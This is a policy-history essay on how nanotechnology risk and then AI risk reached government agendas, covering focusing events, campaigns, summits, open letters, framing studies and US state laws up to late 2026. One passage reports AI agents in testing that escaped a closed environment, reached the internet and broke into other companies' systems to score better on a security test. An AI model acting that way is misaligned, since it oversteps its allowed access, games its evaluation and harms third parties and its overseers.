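In April 2005 the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, started the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. The project, directed by Rejeski, acted as a policy entrepreneur. It published proposals for new laws and testified to Congress. Because no agency knew which products contained nanomaterials, it also compiled its own public list.

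The list held about 50 products in 2005, more than 1,000 by August 2009 and 1,300 by the end of 2010. No other number showed as clearly that people were coming into contact with the technology. *Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017), a study of flu and Ebola policy, gives a reason to expect such a slow rise to matter. Officials often ignore an indicator that climbs gradually, but if they notice it, they have time to draft proposals and build coalitions, as they did over bird flu.

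Product counts were a much weaker indicator than disease cases because customers wanted the products, such as stain-resistant trousers. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that members of Congress praised nanotechnology at a 2011 hearing for the jobs it might bring to their districts. DeLeo also points out that officials seldom dispute public health figures but argue over most other indicators. The project's list depended on manufacturers' own claims. In *Nanotechnology in the real world*, Vance and colleagues (2015) found that 71% of the 1,814 products they checked came with too little information to confirm that they contained nanomaterials.

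There was less visible evidence of harm from nanotechnology than from pandemic influenza or global warming, the other two cases in DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking*, but two incidents might have become focusing events. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and shops withdrew it. German investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles. In 2009 Chinese doctors reported that seven women who had worked with a spray coating in a poorly ventilated factory had severe lung damage, and that two had died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs.

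Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele (2016), in *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies*, expected the Chinese study to make news because it was new, alarming and controversial. They found almost no mention of it in English-language newspapers, though websites covered it more. The deaths meet only some of Birkland's criteria. People had suffered harm in an identifiable place, but the exposure had lasted months, and readers learned about it from a medical journal long afterwards. Other scientists questioned in letters to the journal whether nanoparticles were to blame. American officials could reasonably attribute the deaths to bad ventilation in a foreign factory.

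The timing of the deaths may not have helped either, because journalists had no running story to fit them into. Friedman and Egolf's *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (2011) found few articles on health and environmental risks in the American and British press between 2000 and 2009. In March 2010, AOL News published an investigative series that accused the government of neglecting the danger. Bosso writes that the series got little public notice but worried people who promoted the technology, and federal officials responded quickly.

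Campaigners had trouble keeping nanotechnology together as one issue. In a dissertation on American nanotechnology policy, Kim found two stable opposing coalitions and an EPA whose position was less consistent. Bosso expected no lasting movement devoted to nanotechnology alone, because a nanoscale germ killer counts as a pesticide and a nanoscale cancer treatment as a drug, and groups that already follow pesticides or drugs would take up each one. Nanotechnology would then disappear from the agenda as a single issue, even if regulators were paying attention to many of its products.

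### Was the response proportionate?

Attention may have stayed low because the danger was modest. Clayton Teague, who ran the federal coordinating office for nanotechnology, argued this in a reply to AOL News. He called the risk "essentially theoretical" and wrote that officials should balance it against new products, economic growth and jobs. His office noted that spending on environmental, health and safety research had grown from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010.

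Later evidence partly supports him. Researchers have not traced any large outbreak of disease to engineered nanoparticles. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, classified one type of multi-walled carbon nanotube as possibly causing cancer in humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. Bosso, who is critical of American regulation, also thinks most of the hazards are familiar. Employers already know how to protect workers from silica and asbestos dust and need not wait for proof that a nanomaterial is uniquely dangerous.

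But by 2010 officials had gathered too little information to know that the danger was modest. The $91.6 million was just over 5% of that year's $1.7 billion in federal nanotechnology research. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 18% of the projects counted as safety research in 2006 were not mainly about safety. 2020 Science's *Nanotechnology Policy* (2009), slides by the project's science adviser Andrew Maynard, quotes an expert review that found the federal research strategy had no vision or clear objectives. Mihail Roco, a leading architect of the national programme, had already acknowledged shortcomings in how governments handled the risks in Renn and Roco (2006), *Nanotechnology and the Need for Risk Governance*.

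Rejeski cites an estimate that testing 190 nanomaterials already in production would cost between $249 million and almost $1.2 billion, and that the more thorough approach would take 34 to 53 years. No government would sensibly hold back every product for that long, so the estimate is a good argument for testing the most suspicious materials first, such as long, straight nanotubes. It does not justify relying on companies to volunteer data when most had not done so.

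Proportionality is a stronger reason for giving little attention to self-replicating machines. Nobody has built one, there was no plausible way to build one soon, and a regulator in 2003 would have had nothing to inspect. Congress could still have ordered the study that Drexler's supporters wanted. It would have cost very little, and if Smalley was right, its findings would have supported him.

The lack of an outbreak linked to nanoparticles is still weak evidence against diseases that take decades to appear. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Workers who first handled carbon nanotubes in the mid-2000s are only now entering that period.

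## How AI risk reached governments without a disaster

The American nanotechnology act of 2003 mentioned superhuman AI, but this led to no office, budget or rule. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That same week, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test such models. AI had caused no disaster in the meantime, and the people who had worried most about losing control of it were a fairly small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors.

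### What federal documents cited before ChatGPT

Schiff's count of events cited in federal documents between 2016 and 2020 shows that little of that worry had reached American officials. He classed 96% of the events as traditional, a category that included technical advances, computer victories in games, adoption of AI by companies and agencies, and rivalry with other countries.

Schiff defines a focusing event more loosely than Birkland does. He counted gradual developments and events with no particular location, so many of his traditional events, such as the spread of AI through industry, would fail Birkland's test. He also filed "expert concerns" under traditional events, so the 96% figure alone does not show that officials ignored expert warnings. The near absence of Hawking's and Musk's warnings is better evidence. So is the absence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do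 most kinds of intellectual work as well as people) from his list of policy problems, which includes only those that came up more than once per document on average.

Actual harms drew no more attention than warnings. By 2020 police had arrested people whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified, and a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Very few such incidents appear in the documents. Some of them fit Birkland's definition quite well, so sudden, visible harm was evidently not enough to interest these agencies. Schiff allows that such incidents may have influenced legislators or the public in ways his documents would not record.

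Schiff explains the gap partly with Kingdon's tests for a proposal. Agencies took up problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and passed over those that did not. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reported wide agreement that technical standards should reflect ethical concerns but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Agencies also saw AI in terms of their existing duties. The road safety agency could deal with car crashes, but no agency was responsible for AI in general. Schiff predicted that advocates who turned their concerns into concrete proposals might find a willing audience. He finished revising the paper in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

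### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions, on November 30, 2022. Developers could already use similar language models, so specialists learned little new about the technology. Unlike those models, ChatGPT was free for anyone to try.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event. They analysed 3.8 million posts about ChatGPT by 1.6 million Twitter users in 117 countries over the next two months. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join the discussion early and to like the product, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had drawn much less discussion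 earlier in the year. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that writing matters to more jobs than pictures do, and that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft made the chatbot look important.

The study also describes ChatGPT's launch as a carefully staged media event. This probably overstates how much OpenAI planned, since the company called ChatGPT a research preview and its staff later said the response had surprised them. The study measures what Twitter users wrote, so it cannot show what officials thought. Congress did become more interested at about the same time, as the number of witnesses at its AI hearings rose about sevenfold between 2022 and 2023.

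### Two letters and a summit

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on March 22, 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Well-known AI researchers and company heads signed it, but no laboratory paused.

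In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It made no specific proposals, but the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, also signed, having just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure gave him some of the credibility that biologists gained when they gave up their own experiments, whereas the company heads continued to develop AI after signing.

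In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced the summit that took place at Bletchley in November. In the United States, seven companies promised the White House in July to let outsiders test their models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit, required developers to report on their largest training runs. The Bletchley declaration was talk, the British and American AI safety institutes were organisation, and the American reporting duty was a binding rule. AI had therefore reached all three levels of institutional attention within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

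The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, and both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, dropping the word "safety". The institutes survived, as Downs would have expected of offices that governments create while interest is high. In 2024 the American institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

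### People with proposals ready

The campaigners of 2023 had been working on AI risk for years. The Future of Life Institute had published an earlier open letter in January 2015, which Hawking and Musk signed, and Musk gave $10 million for research. The letter led to grants but, judging by Schiff's documents, had little effect on federal agencies.

By 2023, people worried about AI risk also had proposals that governments could carry out. Three weeks after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute recommended measures including outside audits of the most capable models, controls on access to large amounts of computing power, and national AI agencies. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a small American nonprofit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money. Governments adopted testing but ignored the call for a pause. They could hire people to examine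 a model, but no agency in 2023 had the power to stop a company from training one.

Some of the advocates then went to work for governments. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in an April essay about a race to build "God-like AI", became chair of the British taskforce in June. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose biosecurity programme took an early interest in mirror life, funded the Center for AI Safety and fellowships that placed technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

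The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's launch, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Starting that year, the Future of Life Institute pressed EU legislators to cover general-purpose systems as well. On December 6, 2022, six days after the launch, the member states agreed on a version that did, using clauses they had drafted months earlier. ChatGPT made the subject far more prominent, and in 2023 the European Parliament asked for stricter duties on developers. European officials started writing the law without an event to prompt them, much as the EU's existing chemicals law already covered nanoparticles.

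### Company leaders and wealthy donors

Critics object that the people who gained access in 2023 were often rich or had products to sell. In June of that year, a *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of current AI, questioned the credibility of people who had promoted the technology and then warned that it might end the world. The donors were also easy to criticize. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth several hundred million dollars.

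Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the prominence of AI executives in warnings about extinction doesn't mean they control the debate. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society who had no stake in AI companies. They also reject the claim that the warnings attracted investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern about risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the outcome, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

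The point about investment is convincing, but the one about the signatories is weaker, because a list of names does not show who met the prime minister. Sunak met the heads of three laboratories in May. In October, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in a public letter that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Asilomar's organisers faced the same complaint in 1975, and in both cases a short guest list probably made agreement easier.

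News coverage offers a partial check on whether governments were just following the public debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract about 47,700 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Harms to society came up most often, followed by legal and rights-related problems. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories. The study left out news in other languages, and paywalls and dead links excluded most of the articles it found. If the ranking is roughly right, existential risk did not crowd other harms out of the news, contrary to some critics' fears, and the emphasis on catastrophe at Bletchley did not come from general press coverage. That supports the critics' view that a few well-placed people mattered a great deal.

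### Sweden and Germany

In Sweden, scholars warned about AI but the national government did not take up the cause. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, company representatives 15, politicians 14, campaign organisations 10, and people with both academic and business posts four. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch, especially those about immediate problems such as bias.

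Only 11 pieces dealt with long-term or existential risk. Their authors were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and economists, and one person wrote all four of the mathematicians' pieces. None were by politicians or computer scientists, although computer scientists wrote 15 pieces in all. The published breakdown by type of author has small discrepancies that do not affect these findings.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate, but opinion pages suit professors, and politicians can act without writing for them. More interestingly, the warnings had little visible effect in Sweden, even though Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the pause letter, is Swedish and often appears in the national press. Swedish politicians could leave the subject to Brussels. The paper describes the European Commission's legislation as a response to the arguments over risk in 2023, but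 the Commission had published its proposal in 2021.

Political scientists coded 1,035 statements about AI made in Germany between November 2017 and November 2019, when the government was preparing and then introducing a national AI strategy. The statements came from two newspapers, the federal parliament and a public consultation. People in all three venues mostly agreed that AI policy was about technology, business and education, but they disagreed about remedies. Members of parliament talked mostly about investment and education, while newspapers gave more space to regulation and to self-regulation by companies. Regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the press after the government adopted its strategy, so official action may have shaped the debate as much as it responded to it.

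In Kingdon's terms, Germany had a recognised subject but no agreed proposal. The coders sorted problems into standard policy topics, with no separate category for fear of losing control of AI, so the study cannot show whether anyone raised it. Germany's later position fits the early emphasis on industry. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it joined France and Italy in proposing that developers of the most capable models regulate themselves under codes of conduct.

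### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT's release was sudden for outsiders, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. But it hurt nobody at first, and the people it might harm did not form a definable community, so it falls well short of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It fits Kingdon's looser definition because ministers could try it themselves and get a fluent answer.

ChatGPT could also have worked as the kind of fast-rising indicator that DeLeo and colleagues compared to an event. It had 100 million weekly users within a year. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth, though a researcher later disputed the ranking. These figures gave officials a sense of how quickly AI was spreading and improving, but they did not measure harm, and OpenAI was selling the model whose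 exam results it published.

The record best fits a third possibility, that ChatGPT created an opening for people who were already prepared. The Future of Life Institute issued similar warnings in 2015 and 2023, backed by some of the same famous people, but governments acted only after the second. The measures they took, such as testing models and setting up specialist bodies, came from proposals that campaigners had already made. In Sweden, academics wrote about the danger but seem to have had no comparable access to ministers, and the national government did little.

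This evidence does not show how much of the attention came from the opening and how much from the campaigners who used it. Between 2015 and 2023 the campaigners also gained money, Hinton's support and the signatures of the company heads. ChatGPT probably helped with the last two, but Open Philanthropy's grants had been growing without it. Countries also copied one another, so Britain and the United States are not independent cases.

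### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026 the AI laboratories became the main source of alarm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces this change to a series of announcements. On April 7 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On June 4 the company called for a mechanism that would let countries pause AI development together, and reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

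The Trump administration opposed most regulation of AI during its first year. The new models prompted it to change course, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version he signed on June 2 asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review a model before release (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). It created a voluntary framework and did not require licences (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

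Anthropic's announcement led to federal action in eight weeks, and officials responded to the specific danger it had exposed, hacking. Both facts fit the event explanation. But the government already knew how to examine models before release, because NIST had been doing it under the 2024 agreements. Sacks and the other callers seem to have acted as gatekeepers, with enough influence to narrow the order but not to stop it.

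On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems to get a better score on a security test. Axios reported at least two victims, the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while CNN mentioned one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its training because of the incident.

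A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make the technology improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By early August the count had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The organisers probably could not have drafted a text and collected so many names in seven days, so the break-in more likely helped the letter's reception than inspired it.

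In their letter, the staff asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate AI slowdown would need. Fortune (2026) accurately describes these as tools for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. CNN overstated the request when it reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down. The staff wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

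The signatories had access to government that campaigners usually lack. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. This access was apparently not enough to produce a policy.

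By early December Congress had passed no law on the subject, although members had introduced several bills. One reason may be that *Pacing the Frontier*, unlike the 1974 request from Berg's group, names no agency or date, and its signatories promised nothing about their own work. According to the letter, the necessary tools do not exist yet, so even officials who fully agreed with it would have had no finished proposal to adopt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this gap. He commented on the letter that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

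In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. He opposed a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

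Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes rules to suit itself, according to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford evaluators more easily than a new one, but the rules might still reduce the risk. Amodei's plan is a better test of the entrepreneur explanation than the employees' letter, because it gives officials something specific to adopt or reject. The plan was only weeks old in early December, too soon to count the lack of a law as a failure.

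### The November outages

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of U.S. flights in 25 years. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the outages drew attention to AI, even though the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

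AI did have an indirect connection to the cluster of failures. Organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause new failures. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage at the National Security Agency. That explanation covers only one of the failures, and it does not describe an AI attack on the country's infrastructure.

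People attributed the outages to AI because the events of the spring and summer had prepared them to. Officials had connected the laboratory accidents of 2014 to flu experiments in much the same way. The reaction to the outages is therefore better evidence of how prominent AI already was on the public agenda than of its dangers. A grounding in November 2021 would probably have led to questions about old equipment.

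| Event | Harm | Fit with Birkland's definition | Government response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | None at launch | Partial: sudden and public, but with no clear harm or victims | Testing institutes in Britain and the US, and a US reporting rule, within a year |
| Claude Mythos announcement, April 2026 | None reported; it revealed a possible one | Partial: the company chose when to disclose it | Voluntary US review of new models, after eight weeks |
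| OpenAI agents' break-in, July 2026 | Intrusions into other companies' systems | Close, although OpenAI knew before the public did | No new federal law |
| Outages, November 2026 | Grounded flights and lost services | Close, but with no evidence that AI was the common cause | Too early to tell |

Of the events caused by AI, the July break-in fits Birkland's definition best, but it has so far brought less government action than the two product announcements, which fit it only partly. Officials had a workable response available after both announcements, but in July the people raising the alarm were still asking for someone to invent one. Four events are too few to prove that this made the difference. ChatGPT also had a year to prompt government action, while the break-in has had less than five months.

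## Competing frames and party politics in AI policy

Officials who agree that AI needs their attention can still disagree about what kind of problem it is. The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 described the most capable models as a possible source of catastrophe. At a summit in Paris fifteen months later, the American vice president described AI as an economic opportunity. Several groups had been promoting rival descriptions of AI for years, each of which supported different laws.

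### Four frames

In a study of American debate between 2017 and 2019, the political scientist Daniel Schiff distinguished frames of innovation, ethics and competition with China. He added that a safety frame had since become popular. The table uses these four frames and includes job losses among the present harms.

| Frame | What the problem is | Who uses it | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Too little investment, or too much regulation, could cost the country prosperity | Technology investors, many companies, the Trump administration in 2025 | Research funding, training, fewer rules |
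| Rivalry with China | A country that falls behind in AI loses military and economic power | Defence officials and members of both US parties | Defence research, limits on chip exports |
| Present harms | AI already discriminates against people, helps to watch them and threatens their jobs | Civil rights groups, unions, many academics | Audits for bias, bans on some uses, help for workers |
| Catastrophic risk | The most capable models could escape control or help someone attack on a large scale | Safety campaigners, some leading AI scientists, heads of the largest laboratories | Testing, licences, a pause or a ban |

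*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless its goals match ours, wants governments to jointly halt or strictly control AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto presents technology as the answer to every material problem and regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such texts present AI's future as largely settled and so narrow the options governments consider.

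They didn't trace any text to a law. A single text also makes a camp look more united than it is. People who fear catastrophe have supported everything from disclosure rules to an outright ban on superintelligence. A frame seems to rule out some remedies more reliably than it determines which one people support, which weakens the prediction that the remedy will match the description of the risk.

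Speakers also combine frames. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argued in 2025 that AI could destroy tens of millions of American jobs, and in 2026 he proposed a ban on superintelligence. People who want fewer rules cite the rivalry with China, because rules might slow American companies down, but the same rivalry is also used to justify strict limits on selling advanced chips. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that may have reached China through another company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

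### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Many people who work on bias and surveillance say that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

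This is good evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about governments. A person can take on a new worry without worrying less about others, but Hilgartner and Bosk described institutions as having a limited carrying capacity for problems, and surveys cannot test that limit.

The disagreement over catastrophe is also less about values than it sounds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The paired conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of cases on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

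Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, thinks the danger from AI is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether displaced workers will recover without help and whether government action is still justified if the transition benefits people on average.

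Compromise may be no easier on AI than it was on cloning, even though the AI disagreement is about forecasts, which evidence can in principle settle, while the cloning disagreement was about the moral status of embryos. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence. Legislators, unlike podcast guests, also have to decide who pays for a precaution.

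### From Bletchley to Paris

The international AI summits changed names as their focus shifted. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, President Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Britain complained that the text gave too little attention to national security and the practical side of global governance.

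The evidence about the danger had not become more reassuring. An international AI safety report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit and covered loss of control among many other risks. The description of the problem still shifted toward growth, as the framing explanation would predict. But a new American government had taken office three weeks before the summit, and the host country wanted investors. Politicians who already preferred the growth frame had gained the power to set the agenda, so the summit is weak evidence that the frame itself persuaded anyone.

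The new frame did not last either. After the announcements and incidents of 2026, Vance said AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

### Whose words reach legislators?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion influences Congress. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort them by frame and compared the weekly counts.

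In weeks when public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress tweeted about AI roughly 22% more than usual. The reverse effect, of Congress on the public, was only about 2%. Among individual frames, the public's influence held for innovation, at about 20%. The estimates for ethics (13%) and rivalry with China (about 4%) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Yet over those three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half, and the share about China rose from almost none to about a quarter. The public's use of the ethics frame rose only from 5 or 6% of tweets to 8%. Members must have picked up much of their concern from sources other than the public, perhaps from advocates, experts or the incidents themselves.

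The study found no sign that the public influences Congress on ethics, but it could easily have missed a modest effect because members posted only a few AI tweets a week. Schiff warns that an outside event could have moved the public and Congress in the same week. People who add #AI to their posts are probably keener on the technology than most voters.

Advocates can also write to legislators directly. In a field experiment published in 2023, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and his fellow political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and the researchers tracked whether recipients engaged with the material. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, even though legislators might be expected to want facts on a technical subject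 like AI. Opening a link takes little effort, however, and the experiment can't show that either kind of email led to a bill.

### What made early AI laws partisan

Schiff and Jackson Schiff joined the political scientist Robin Jacobson to ask when AI divides the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* starts from a survey that they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. The offices of 129 legislators in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%.

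The parties agreed on generalities. Almost everyone (96%) supported managing AI carefully, 65% preferred to start regulating now, and 73% thought innovators needed to take social and ethical risks more seriously. They divided over how government should act. Democrats were more likely to choose formal regulation (67%, compared with 38% of Republicans), and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI. They also disagreed about particular uses, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

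Only about 43 Democrats answered, so each of their percentages could easily be ten points off. Legislators who answered a survey about AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. The four laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied alongside the survey are more informative, because they show what legislators did.

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. His first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied that the software discriminated by race. He replaced that requirement with one that let the public inspect the tools, and the amended bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews had support from both parties. But when Democrats proposed in 2021 that some employers also report the race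 of applicants and hires, a group of Republicans voted against the measure, although it contained no penalties.

Colorado's two laws drew different party support. In 2021, a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, while ten insurance associations and other business witnesses opposed it or asked for major changes. In 2022, a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes, although it was tougher. Six academics testified for it, and few companies argued against it.

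Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI becomes partisan when advocates tie it to an issue on which the parties already have positions, such as race, or when they propose strong government powers. They call the deliberate choice of a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping". It resembles the venue shopping that Baumgartner and Jones described, except that advocates choose not only which institution considers AI but also which subject it belongs to. The Colorado sponsors, for example, combined policing with education.

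All four cases are laws that passed, so the study may understate how often party conflict stops a bill. It also covers the years before ChatGPT. If its conclusion holds, catastrophic risk has an advantage over bias as a subject for legislation because neither party owned the issue at first, but it loses that advantage when its supporters ask for licences and shutdown powers.

### A veto and three state laws

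The first big fight over the most capable models took place among Democrats. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue developers that failed to do so. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

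Newsom asked academics and other experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, by the same sponsor. SB 53 still addressed catastrophic risk but replaced most of the vetoed bill's obligations with disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Party can't explain the veto, since the governor and the legislative majority were from the same party. The change in policy tools does fit the pattern in Idaho and Illinois, where a softer rule survived objections that had threatened a stricter one.

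New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's support suggests that disclosure has become the common ground. How much disclosure achieves depends on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

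### Who should write the rules

Companies and their allies in Washington wanted to replace state laws with a single national rule or no rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

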